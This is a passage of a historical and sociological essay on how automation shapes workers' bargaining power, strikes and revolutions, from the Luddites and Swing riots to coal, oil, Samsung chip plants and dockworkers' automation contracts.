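The determinist's best answer is that conflict determines which labour-saving design prevails, while competition ensures that one does. Brenner's account of competition implies that self-acting mules would spread once they made yarn more cheaply, whether or not spinners went on strike. The fourteen firms' records show that the machine brought renewed gains in productivity, especially in coarser yarns. Cohen's theory requires only that productive power grows, whichever machine is responsible.

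The history of record-playback gives this answer some support. Lloyd Sponaugle and Leif Eric de Neergaard applied for patents on similar systems in 1944 and 1945. In 1947 both GE and the Canadian inventor Eric Leaver demonstrated working versions. Several attempts in so short a time suggest that new electronics had made some kind of automatic machine tool likely, with or without a strike at GE.

But the best design doesn't necessarily win in a competitive market. Suppose numerical control at first costs four times as much as record-playback. If government money helps to halve its price every five years while nobody improves record-playback, the two cost the same after ten years, and numerical control is half the price after fifteen. Buyers will then prefer numerical control, but that doesn't show it was the better choice at the start. Early Air Force support could therefore have influenced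 buyers' choices even after the subsidies ended.

High wages and labour shortages can also lead employers to automate without a strike. Robert Allen argued that high British wages encouraged the first spinning machines, though other historians have found that hand spinners' wages were low and not rising. Aurich and Dittmar also found no rise in factory spinners' wages before the self-acting mule. But a strike can make employers expect higher wages, so the effects of wages and conflict are hard to separate.

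In 1836, mill owners in Preston considered self-acting mules partly because a new Factory Act had restricted child labour. They hoped to hire adult handloom weavers as piecers and attendants instead. An ageing workforce can create a similar shortage today. If 40 machinists retire from a company each year and it can hire only 20, it has a reason to automate even if it gets on well with its workers.

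Technology may act more independently in its long-run effects on skill. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, argues that Marx can be read as expecting modern industry to raise workers' skills over time, although employers sometimes reduce them in particular places. If skills do rise this way, employers who choose machines that need less skill today may still find that changing technology requires more education later. But Adler is mainly interpreting Marx, and he claims only that the evidence makes such a trend plausible enough to discuss.

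In the four cases, technology has some independent influence, but less than determinism requires. It limits what people can build at a given time, as the mill owners discovered when Roberts's first machine failed. It also creates opportunities that nobody planned, as when the steam engine made it easier to hire workers in towns. But even the claim that competition was bound to make some labour-saving machine prevail depends on more than technology, because competition is a social relation and governments can change what it rewards. That claim also leaves out differences that matter to workers, such as whether a machinist or an office programmer controls the machine.

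Employers also directed the technology they used against strikers. The mill owners who called on Roberts in 1824 acted together and knew what they wanted the machine to do.

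## Whether automation weakens or concentrates workers' power

The mill owners who asked for a self-acting mule wanted to depend less on a few well-paid spinners. But automation can also make an employer more dependent on the few workers who remain, because each of them can stop equipment worth more money.

### What one striker can cost

Suppose a plant makes goods worth $1,000,000 a day with 1,000 workers. If they all strike and the plant stops, the owner loses $1,000 of output a day per striker. If machines replace 950 of them and output stays the same, a strike by the remaining 50 still costs the owner $1,000,000 a day, or $20,000 per striker. If each worker earns $200 a day, the owner also saves only $10,000 a day in wages during the smaller strike, compared with $200,000 when all 1,000 strike.

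But 50 people are easier to do without. Managers and engineers might keep the machines running, and a company can train 50 replacements much faster than 1,000. If the plant can run at 60 per cent without the strikers, the strike costs $400,000 a day. That is still $8,000 per striker, but an owner deciding whether to give in will look at the total, which has fallen by more than half.

The 50 are also cheap to buy off. Doubling the pay of 1,000 workers would cost a fifth of the plant's output, but doing the same for 50 would cost 1 per cent. An owner might readily agree to double their pay, and the 950 people who used to work there would gain nothing.

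The cost of a strike also depends on whether another plant can make the goods. If a company runs six identical plants at five-sixths of capacity and workers strike at one, the other five can make up all the lost output. The number of workers in a plant is therefore a poor guide to their power unless we also know how easily the owner can replace them and how easily customers can get the product elsewhere.

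### Coal and oil

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell thought that differences like these had shaped modern democracy. His article *Carbon democracy* (2009) contrasted coal with oil. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries got most of their energy from a few coalfields, through a small number of railway lines and docks, so miners, railwaymen and dockers could cut it off. Miners were also hard to supervise, because they worked underground in pairs and made most of their own decisions. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for major industries. Mitchell argued that the threat of such strikes helped push owners and politicians to accept universal suffrage and the welfare state.

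Oil needs fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy, because underground pressure brings it to the surface. Oil workers work above ground, where managers can watch them, and pumps and pipelines do much of the work that railwaymen did for coal. Coal moved through a branching network with a single main route that strikers could block. Oil often had several possible routes, rather like the company with six plants, so if a strike closed one oilfield, tankers could change course and load at another. According to Mitchell, American planners promoted oil in Europe after the Second World War partly to weaken the coal miners.

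Mitchell's own examples show that oil workers could still be powerful. In 1948, strikers in Iraq shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied fuel to the other stations on the pipeline, for two weeks. The company surrounded them with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. The strikers then set out to march to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah and sent their leaders to prison. In Saudi Arabia, oil workers held a general strike in 1956 and demanded a constitution and the right to form unions and political parties. The authorities imprisoned or deported the leaders.

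These workers could stop the oil, but they lost to armed force. This suggests that the difference Mitchell found between coal and oil was partly a difference between countries where workers already had some political rights and countries where they had almost none. Coal strikes could also fail. The British General Strike of 1926, called in support of the miners, collapsed after nine days, and in 1984–85 the British government outlasted a year-long miners' strike with the help of stockpiled coal.

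Mitchell claimed that different ways of organising energy open up or narrow political possibilities, not that a fuel determines a country's politics. I think he is right, but governments, armies and unions still decide a lot. In Haifa in 1936, for example, Britain defeated a strike by putting naval engineers in charge of the railway and using Jewish workers to keep the oil refinery and the docks open. Arab insurgents then blew up the pipeline several times. An installation with few workers may be hard to stop by striking but easy to sabotage, even for people who don't work there.

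### Technicians in automated plants

In *La Nouvelle Classe ouvrière* (1963), the French sociologist Serge Mallet predicted that technicians in automated industries such as oil refining would lead a new radicalism. They understood production as a whole, so they could see where management was running it badly, and he expected them to demand control over the company as well as higher pay. In Mallet's account, these technicians could both stop production and run it, whereas Gorz later thought that workers could still stop it but no longer run it.

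The American sociologist Robert Blauner expected nearly the opposite. According to Knudsen (1989), Blauner compared several kinds of production technology in American firms, and his work supported the view that automation reconciles workers to the company.

Duncan Gallie's *In search of the new working class* (1978) tested both predictions by comparing four highly automated British Petroleum refineries, two in France and two in Britain. If the technology shaped workers' attitudes, those attitudes should have been much the same in both countries. Gallie surveyed the workers and studied their pay, their unions and how their work was organised.

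The French workers were far more critical of management and less willing to accept its authority than the British workers, who mostly thought it legitimate. Gallie attributed this difference to national institutions. In Britain, union representatives negotiated over pay and how the work was organised, so managers usually had some consent for what they did. French managers decided more on their own, and French unions put more effort into persuading workers that their interests conflicted with the company's.

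The results count against both Mallet and Blauner, since workers with the same employer and similar machines were neither uniformly radical nor uniformly content. But because Gallie kept the technology roughly constant, his comparison can't show how much difference a change in technology would make. He would have needed to include plants with less automation in both countries to show that. Automation might still increase technicians' power everywhere, while national institutions influence what they use it for.

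### A night shift at Samsung

South Korea has more robots per factory worker than any other country, and in 2026 it had a wave of labour disputes. One dispute allows an unusually direct comparison between more and less automated production. On 23 April, members of Samsung Electronics' unions rallied at the company's Pyeongtaek chip complex, and many skipped the night shift. According to Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%*, output fell by 18.4 per cent on the memory lines and by 58.1 per cent on the foundry lines, which make chips to customers' designs. The worst-affected memory line lost 33.1 per cent, less than the 42.7 per cent lost on the least affected foundry line.

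Memory lines make large numbers of a few standard products and are highly automated. Foundry lines may handle hundreds of different designs and need skilled people at many steps. The comparison suggests automation made the stoppage less effective, at least for one night.

However, the figures don't include how many people were missing from each line. Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026) attributes the totals to the union, which had a reason to exaggerate the losses, though less reason to exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of line. Memory was earning Samsung enormous profits while the foundry business was losing money, so the smaller fall in memory output may have cost the company more.

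The unions then planned an 18-day strike by nearly 48,000 people, starting on 21 May. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung narrowly avoids 18-day chip strike after last-minute wage deal* cites an estimate that Samsung could lose 1 trillion won a day if production halted, or about 21 million won ($14,000) per striker. JPMorgan expected production to fall but not stop, and estimated the lost revenue at a little over 4 trillion won for the 18 days, or roughly $3,000 per striker per day (Gioino, 2026, *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants*). Much of the strikers' leverage therefore depended on whether the machines could keep running without them.

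A long stoppage could also do damage that one missed shift would not. Silicon wafers spoil if they wait too long between steps, and Gioino puts their cost at $20,000 each. All About Industries' *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung* reports that automated lines could take two or three more weeks after the strike to return to normal output.

#### How courts limited the strikes

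The same fragility gave Samsung a legal argument against the strike. On 18 May a court ordered the unions not to interfere with work that protected wafers and equipment, or pay 100 million won for each day they did so. Kim (2026) reports in *'Maintain normal levels' in court ruling* that Samsung thought this work required about 7,000 of its 78,000 chip staff, while the unions said a smaller weekend crew would be enough. Under either estimate, most members could still strike, but they could not use the threat of ruined wafers, which would probably have cost Samsung the most.

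Courts went further at Samsung Biologics, a drug manufacturer in the same group. *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes* (Kim, 2026) reports that in October a court raised the number of processes that had to continue during strikes from three to nine. When about 400 of the union's roughly 4,000 members began a partial strike in November, key production had to stay at normal levels. *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike* (Nam, 2026) describes the risk of serious disruption as relatively low. These workers may have had a strong position in production, but the law prevented them from using it.

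#### Who gained from the deal

Samsung Electronics and its union averted the strike on 20 May, when they agreed, with the labour minister mediating, on a deal that promised some employees bonuses of more than $400,000. According to 권 (2026), a Korean report on a parliamentary hearing, 80 per cent of the votes were in favour. But employees who made phones, televisions and appliances received only 6 million won, or about $4,000.

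About 18,000 people soon left the union, and it lost its majority status, as Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026) describes. By November, organisers were forming a sixth union at the company. The union had used the memory workers' structural power to win a very large bonus, but it lost much of its associational power because of how it shared out the gains. It will find it harder to win support from phone and television workers next time, especially if automation reduces what the memory workers can do alone.

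People outside the chip plants also had leverage, because a company that automates production can still depend on lorry drivers to expand it. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reports that a June strike by drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete disrupted the construction of new plants for Samsung and its rival SK Hynix.

### Ports and the terms of automation

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts bargained directly over automation. In October 2024 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), held a three-day strike that caused backlogs at about three dozen ports. The union quickly won a pay rise of 62 per cent over six years, which takes the top rate from $39 to $63 an hour. The two sides did not agree on automation until January 2025, and more than 45,000 members approved the contract in February, according to Maritime Professional's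 *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* (2025).

The ILA claimed it had won "full protection against automation". The contract rules out fully automated terminals and equipment until it expires in September 2030. But Supply Chain Dive (2025) reports that "fully automated" means without any human interaction, so a terminal with a few remote operators would be allowed.

Employers can also keep installing semi-automated cranes, as long as they add one job for each crane. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out that this still leaves less work than there would be without the technology. Suppose ten cranes run for three shifts a day with one operator each, which takes 30 people. If one person can operate five cranes by video, six people are enough, and the ten added jobs bring the total to 16. In New Jersey the added jobs are in maintenance,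 so they may not suit the crane operators they are meant to compensate.

The dockworkers' strike won them a great deal of money and some control over the pace of automation. But every semi-automated crane reduces the number of operators the ports will need when the contract runs out in 2030, so the union may then have to negotiate from a weaker position.

A much smaller group had similar leverage on the West Coast in November 2026. About 250 watchmen, roughly 2 per cent of the workers at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, control the terminal gates. Their employers said a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 21 November, before any strike, as Reuters' *Southern California port employers, watchmen union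 reach tentative deal* (2026) reports.

This is close to the example of the 50 workers, and it shows that a small group can be hard to ignore, but not how long such power lasts. The watchmen could lose most of their power at once if the ports automated the gates, whereas the crane operators are losing theirs one crane at a time.

### What statistics can and can't show

These cases are not a random sample, since newspapers seldom report on workers too weak to threaten a strike. National figures avoid that problem but reflect many causes at once. *The Working Class after the recession*, a Marxist article from the 1980s, reports that employment in Britain's production industries fell by 22.8 per cent between 1978 and 1985, and denies that this meant the end of militancy. Strikes did become much rarer in Britain over the following decades, but the government had also restricted them by law, and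 high unemployment had made them riskier.

Dauth and colleagues found that factory job losses linked to robots in Germany were concentrated where unions were weaker. This suggests that unions influence how robots affect workers, but it is only indirect evidence of how robots affect unions. A better test would compare changes in union membership and strikes between areas with more and fewer robots, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did for employment. Even that could miss part of the effect, because a union can lose half its members while the remaining half become able to stop twice as much production.

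### The AI employees' letter

The people who build AI are perhaps today's closest equivalent to Mallet's technicians. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Like Mallet's technicians, they wanted some say over the direction of their industry, not just better pay.

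However, a petition is weaker evidence of power than a strike. People who sign a letter usually sacrifice less than strikers, who give up their wages, and the companies' work continues. The letter shows what many employees wanted, but not whether they would stop work to get it, or how much their employers would lose if they did. They also asked the government to use its power, which suggests they did not expect to set the pace themselves. Their skills are scarce, so a strike might be very effective, but less so if AI systems took over more of the research.

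### Winning terms and changing owners

Samsung's union demanded 15 per cent of operating profit for bonuses. This would have given workers a much larger share of Samsung's earnings, but shareholders would still have owned the company and chosen its managers.

Unions at the carmakers Hyundai and Kia went further and asked for job guarantees before the companies deploy Atlas, a humanoid robot. Hyundai's union said that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement" and wanted workers' consent before the company invested in new technology. In July it held a three-day partial strike, mainly over bonuses, which could have cost Hyundai more than 18.7 billion won an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). The veto over robots, still only a demand in July, would take some decisions away from owners, but it would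 not let workers choose what to build or how to divide the proceeds.

Strikes are better at winning improved terms than at changing ownership because owners have much more to lose from giving up a plant. The owner of the plant with 50 workers can double their pay for 1 per cent of output, which is far cheaper than a stoppage. But handing over the plant means losing its profits for good, while a strike stops them only temporarily. An owner who expects the strike to end, and has enough money to wait, will therefore hold out. To take over the plant, the workers would have to run it themselves and keep the police from removing them, or get a government to transfer it to them. Fifty technicians may know how to run the plant, but they are too few to put up much resistance to the police or put much pressure on a government. Mitchell's coal miners could put pressure on governments partly because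 there were so many of them and they had railwaymen and dockers as allies.

Owners can also put pressure on governments, and they can do it without organising. On 12 May 2026, during the Samsung dispute, the South Korean president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested paying every citizen a dividend from the AI boom. Investors thought he meant a new tax on the chipmakers. Gioino reports that share prices fell by as much as 5.1 per cent that day, erasing more than $300 billion. That is roughly a hundred times the revenue JPMorgan expected Samsung to lose in an 18-day strike. The losses were on paper, and the market recovered by the next day. But Kim quickly explained that he meant only tax revenue the boom was already producing, and the president's office said the idea was his personal opinion.

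## Who has made revolutions, and what displaced workers have done

Revolutionary governments have taken factories from their owners permanently, but strikers rarely have. The two largest seizures followed the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Chinese Revolution of 1949, and both countries were overwhelmingly agrarian. Factory workers and miners made up perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of Russia's population and less than 1 per cent of China's. Marx had expected workers in the most industrial countries to revolt first, but no advanced industrial country has had a lasting workers' revolution. This history fits poorly with both the view that workers drive revolution and the view that technology does.

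### Skocpol's explanation and the Marxist replies

In *States and Social Revolutions*, Theda Skocpol attributes the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions mainly to state breakdown and peasant revolt, rather than to workers or machines. An old monarchy competing with economically stronger powers needs more money and better administration, but powerful landowners obstruct reform, or war demands more than the economy can supply. The army and the administration break down. Peasants who already have grievances against landlords, and whose villages are used to acting together, can then revolt without soldiers stopping them. In China, where landlords controlled village life more closely, the Communist Party had to organise the peasants first. New leaders finally build a stronger state than the old one.

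Russian workers went on strike in huge numbers in 1905 and 1917. Despite defeat by Japan, most of the army stayed loyal in 1905 and put down the risings. In 1917, after more than two years of world war, the soldiers in Petrograd mutinied within days of the first strikes. The workers' methods had changed much less than the condition of the army, which supports Skocpol's view. On her account, industrial technology helped bring down the tsar mainly by arming Germany rather than by displacing Russian workers.

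Leon Trotsky, a Marxist and one of the leaders of 1917, had offered an answer long before Skocpol wrote. His *History of the Russian Revolution* argued that because industry came to Russia late, with foreign capital and modern methods, it came in giant plants. By his figures, plants with more than 1,000 workers employed 41 per cent of industrial workers in Russia but only 18 per cent in the United States. A small working class could therefore be very powerful in the most important cities. The revolution did begin with a strike by women textile workers in Petrograd. In the national elections that November, Trotsky's party, the Bolsheviks, won about a quarter of the vote across Russia but nearly half in Petrograd and Moscow.

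I think this is a good reply for Russia, as long as it includes the peasants. Most of the soldiers who mutinied came from peasant families, and peasants destroyed the landlords' power by seizing their land. The reply works much less well for China. In 1927 the Nationalists crushed the Communist-led unions in Shanghai, and the party retreated to the countryside. In 1949 its armies, made up largely of peasants, captured the cities.

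Some Marxists say that the Chinese party still represented the working class, which credits workers with a revolution in which most of them played little part. Others, such as the British Trotskyist Tony Cliff, denied that it was a workers' revolution at all. Cliff's position is more consistent, but it requires accepting that somebody other than the workers could abolish private ownership of large industry.

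### Workers and the fall of dictatorships

Social revolutions are too rare for statistics to be much use, but movements against governments are common. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on the social make-up of such movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. They recorded whether industrial workers, the urban middle class, peasants or another group dominated each one, and examined whether democracy followed. They compared the movements with one another, and also with cases without organised mass opposition, since dictatorships sometimes open up without mass protest.

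Movements dominated by industrial workers did better than all the others at bringing about democracy. This result was "very robust", meaning it held when the researchers allowed for other explanations, though the relationship may not be large. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed, and movements dominated by peasants rarely led to democracy. The relationships for workers and the middle class were both stronger in urban societies and in recent decades. In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, a summary for general readers, Dahlum and colleagues suggest that workers can coordinate through unions, social democratic parties and labour networks abroad.

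Peasants were essential to the revolutions of 1917 and 1949, but neither revolution produced a lasting democracy. Workers have been good at bringing about democracy, which is a political change and not a social revolution. A country can hold its first free elections while factories keep their owners, as happened in Brazil and South Africa. Democracy may make a social revolution less likely, because workers who can vote have a safer way to seek change. The finding therefore supports the claim that workers can change who governs, but it is little evidence that they can change the ownership of property.

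#### Does it matter how many workers there are?

The sociologist Adaner Usmani reports in *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology, 2019) that countries became more democratic as a larger share of their working-age people worked in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport. He uses this share to measure how much ordinary people can disrupt the economy. He also reports that a strong landlord class held democracy back. In *Manufacturing Dissent*, Butcher and Svensson (2016) find that major nonviolent campaigns were more likely to begin where manufacturing made up more of GDP. They argue that organised labour gives people large networks that the state depends on economically.

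A dark factory adds to manufacturing's share of GDP but employs hardly anyone. If nonviolent campaigns depend on organised workers, as Butcher and Svensson believe, automation could make those campaigns less likely even in a country that keeps its industrial output. Oil offers a partial check, since it brings in a lot of money with few workers. Pinckney (2020), in *Curving the resource curse*, found that oil and gas revenue makes nonviolent campaigns against autocracies less likely to begin.

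Groups other than industrial workers may also make revolutions. Kurzman and Leahey (2004), in *Intellectuals and Democratization*, found that countries with more highly educated adults became more democratic between 1989 and 1996, though their measures of the working and middle classes mattered too. *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* compared several theories and found that political opportunities predicted uprisings better than modernisation did.

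#### Why the association may mislead

Workers might be more likely to join a movement when the government is already in trouble. Suppose that a dictatorship in crisis has a 30 per cent chance of becoming democratic and a secure one has a 5 per cent chance, regardless of who protests. If 80 per cent of workers' movements but only 20 per cent of peasants' movements occur during crises, democracy will follow 25 per cent of the workers' movements and 10 per cent of the peasants'. Workers will look two and a half times as effective, even though protest makes no difference. *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version of the study, tried to adjust for the fact that movements don't arise at random, and the result for workers held up. But no such test can account for every hidden weakness in a government that workers might have noticed.

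Tactics are another possible explanation. Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen report in *The Pillars of Protest* that 69 per cent of movements dominated by industrial workers are nonviolent, compared with 25 per cent of those led by peasants. Nonviolent movements lead to democracy more often than violent ones, so the method may matter rather than the class. But the two are hard to separate, because workers can do a lot of damage by refusing to work, while peasants who grow their own food have little to withhold from the government.

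Allies also matter. In *Joining forces*, Dahlum (2023) studied campaigns from 1900 to 2013 and found that socially diverse ones were more likely to overthrow authoritarian governments and to leave more democratic institutions behind. The number of protesters did not explain the result. In El Salvador, a mostly peasant rising failed in 1932, but a strike by workers, public employees, peasants and middle-class people brought down the government in 1944. Tunisia's 2011 uprising was also broader than Egypt's, and Tunisia got a decade of democratic improvement while Egypt returned to dictatorship. Diverse movements did better on average despite Dahlum's concern that they might fall apart after winning, since their members may agree on little except whom they want to remove.

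### Protest since 2006

The data in *Who Revolts?* stop in 2006, near the end of an unusually good period for protesters. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) estimated how much mass campaigns for democracy raised a country's chance of becoming democratic in each year from 1900 to 2019. They counted campaigns with at least 1,000 participants and adjusted for income, population and how long the country had been undemocratic. They found no clear effect for most of the twentieth century. An effect appeared in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and was no longer detectable by about 2014.

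A few famous cases don't account for the peak. When the researchers turned randomly chosen successes from the good years into failures, they had to change more than 20 before the peak noticeably flattened. The evidence for the later decline was weaker, since about ten extra successes after 2010 would have removed much of it. The rise and fall did not match changes in repression or in the movements' size, diversity or leadership. Dahl and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that the incentives of rulers and their allies changed. As the Cold War ended, for example, the United States became less willing to protect friendly dictators.

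*Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* (Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger dataset, which covers 1,452 movements from 1789 to 2019. Marianne Dahl (2025), summarising it on social media, wrote that students, workers and intellectuals drive democratic change, while peasants, the middle classes and soldiers usually do not. So workers still do well when the later years are included, but an average over such a long period can't show whether movements led by workers have kept their advantage since 2010.

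Skocpol's emphasis on the state fits this history well. Protesters may need workers among them, but they also need soldiers and officials to change sides.

### The Luddites

A workers' movement is not necessarily a movement of workers displaced by machines. Even the Luddites, the best-known people to resist machines, were only partly displaced. In 1811, framework knitters around Nottingham began breaking stocking frames in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The stocking frame was already more than two centuries old, and the knitters objected to employers who used wide frames to make shoddy goods, hired people without proper training and cut rates of pay.

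In Yorkshire, machines did threaten to replace the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills with power looms. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed districts and made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 it hanged 17 men at York.

The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", which describes the knitters well. They could not legally strike, but they could put pressure on an owner by breaking some of his frames, and some knitters won higher rates for a time. The croppers could gain less from machine-breaking because their employers were learning to manage without them. E. P. Thompson reports that by 1817, of 3,378 croppers in Yorkshire, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work, leaving fewer than one in four fully employed.

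### The Swing riots

Farm labourers in southern and eastern England did more damage to machines in 1830. Threshing, or beating the grain loose with a flail, had supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain, and farmers could run it with women and boys. The riots began in Kent in August and spread to 45 counties. They included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities, often accompanied by threatening letters signed "Captain Swing".

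In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes to find out how much threshing machines contributed to the riots. They identified the machines from farming surveys and from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or machines and riots may have had a common cause. Caprettini and Voth addressed this by comparing parishes with different soils. Early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, which farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines. Clay parishes had not been noticeably calmer than others before 1830, but they had fewer riots once the machines had spread. It is hard to see how clay could have reduced rioting except by limiting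 the use of machines, so this is strong evidence that the machines helped to cause the riots.

The size of the effect is less certain. Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines in their records would have caused over 3,800 riots, more than actually took place. The estimate is probably too high because the newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertisements mentioning one. If each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, the effect falls to around 0.7 riots per machine. My correction is rough, but even the smaller figure is more than twice the average number of riots in a parish.

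Labourers were less likely to riot over machines if they had another way to make a living. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons don't use the soil, so they are weaker evidence than the main result, but they are plausible. A labourer near Manchester could leave for a mill, while one in Wiltshire who had lost both his winter work and his grazing had few choices.

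The army put the riots down, and courts passed 252 death sentences, though most of the condemned escaped execution. The riots may still have slowed the spread of machines. According to an earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, the affected areas adopted new technology and registered patents more slowly for decades afterwards. The published article omits this finding, so it should be treated as tentative.

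#### Did the rioters win reform for other people?

In March 1831 the House of Commons voted 302 to 301 for a bill to extend the right to vote. The government wanted a safer majority and called an election, which it won easily. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, counted the Swing riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency. They found that candidates who favoured reform gained more seats where there had been more riots. By their most cautious estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains since the previous election. They argue that voters saw reform as a way to prevent something worse.

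Saiegh (2024) disagrees in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, arguing that their larger estimates come from assuming that riots had the same effect everywhere, and that the evidence does not support the idea that fear drove voters. Aidt and Franck, in their later study of the Commons vote, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), also gave weight to peaceful campaigning and to politicians' electoral interests. The riots were probably one influence among several.

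Whatever their influence, the labourers did not benefit from it directly. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to better-off householders and tenants, but not to farm labourers.

Revolutions abroad may have done more for workers than riots at home. Rasmussen and Knutsen, in *Reforming to Survive*, trace part of modern social policy to the fear that the Bolsheviks inspired. States facing a greater revolutionary threat expanded their social policies more than other states, and some of these differences lasted for decades. Workers could therefore gain from a foreign revolution if their rulers thought it might spread.

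### Robots and the radical right

People who lose out to machines today can usually vote. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared support for Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential election across American local labour markets. Support was significantly higher in areas more exposed to robots, even after they accounted for imports and offshoring. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president, if exposure to robots had not risen in the years just before the election.

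Even a small effect could produce that result, because Trump won the three states by a total of about 78,000 votes out of nearly 14 million. If fewer than one voter in 200 had switched sides in each state, Clinton would have won all three. Many other things could have moved that many votes, so the study is better evidence that robots helped Trump a little than that they decided the election.

Comparing areas also can't show whether displaced workers or their neighbours changed their votes. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) therefore studied individuals in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each person's exposure to robots, they estimated which occupations similar people would probably have had before robots spread. They combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the person's country was installing robots. They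 didn't rely on present jobs because a man who had lost his job in a car plant and become a security guard would appear safe from robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes such as hostility to immigrants.

Losing work to a machine can turn people against immigrants instead of the machine's owner because voters can choose only among the parties available to them. Radical-right parties offered to bring back a world in which such workers had been better off. They wanted to change who governs and who may enter the country, but seldom proposed to change who owns the robots. Few parties offered to restrict the machines, although there was some demand for it. Frey, Berger and Chen (2017), in an earlier version of *Political Machinery*, cite a survey in which 85 per cent of Americans favoured limiting machines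 to dangerous jobs.

These studies mostly concern factory work and end before generative AI, so their results may not apply to it. The young people whose prospects AI seems to have hurt most wanted to be programmers or office workers, and many have degrees. They have more in common with the students and intellectuals who appear so often in movements for democracy than with laid-off car workers. But students are easy to organise partly because they live and study together, and graduates applying for jobs from home have lost that advantage. I would not assume that they will move to the right just because displaced factory workers did.

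### When displacement leads to revolt

Most displaced workers seem to have done nothing that governments had to deal with. Hand spinners were by far the largest group that machines displaced in industrial Britain, but they resisted little after the 1770s. They worked at home, often part-time, and lost their trade over several decades. Handloom weavers mostly kept weaving as their incomes collapsed, although many later supported the Chartists. In China, older workers in cities with many robots retired early.

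The labourers of 1830 differed from the spinners in ways that help to explain the riots. They lost the same work at the same time of year, they lived near one another, and many had no other job within reach. They also had no vote. People in that position have few peaceful ways to object, and those who can vote or move away have less reason to risk prison. This would explain why threshing machines led to arson and robots led to votes for Trump, but so much else changed between 1830 and 2016 that the comparison is only suggestive.

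Displacement has sometimes led to reform, but usually with the help of people who still had some power. The farm labourers frightened people who could already vote. Boggs's outsiders had the civil rights movement and, for a while, allies in the car plants. Without such help, people whom employers no longer need have found it easier to punish a government than to replace it with one that serves them.

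Displacement has not by itself produced a social revolution. It came closest in 1848, when revolutions broke out across much of Europe. Craftsmen who feared competition from factories fought on the barricades in German cities, and in the Rhineland crowds attacked steamboats that had taken work from the men who towed boats along the river. But bad harvests, a financial crisis, the example of Paris and rulers' loss of confidence also contributed to the revolutions. Many of the craftsmen did not want to take over the factories, and that summer a congress of master craftsmen in Frankfurt asked the new national assembly to restore the guilds and restrict factory production. The Prussian army stayed loyal to its king and had defeated the last of the German risings by the summer of 1849.
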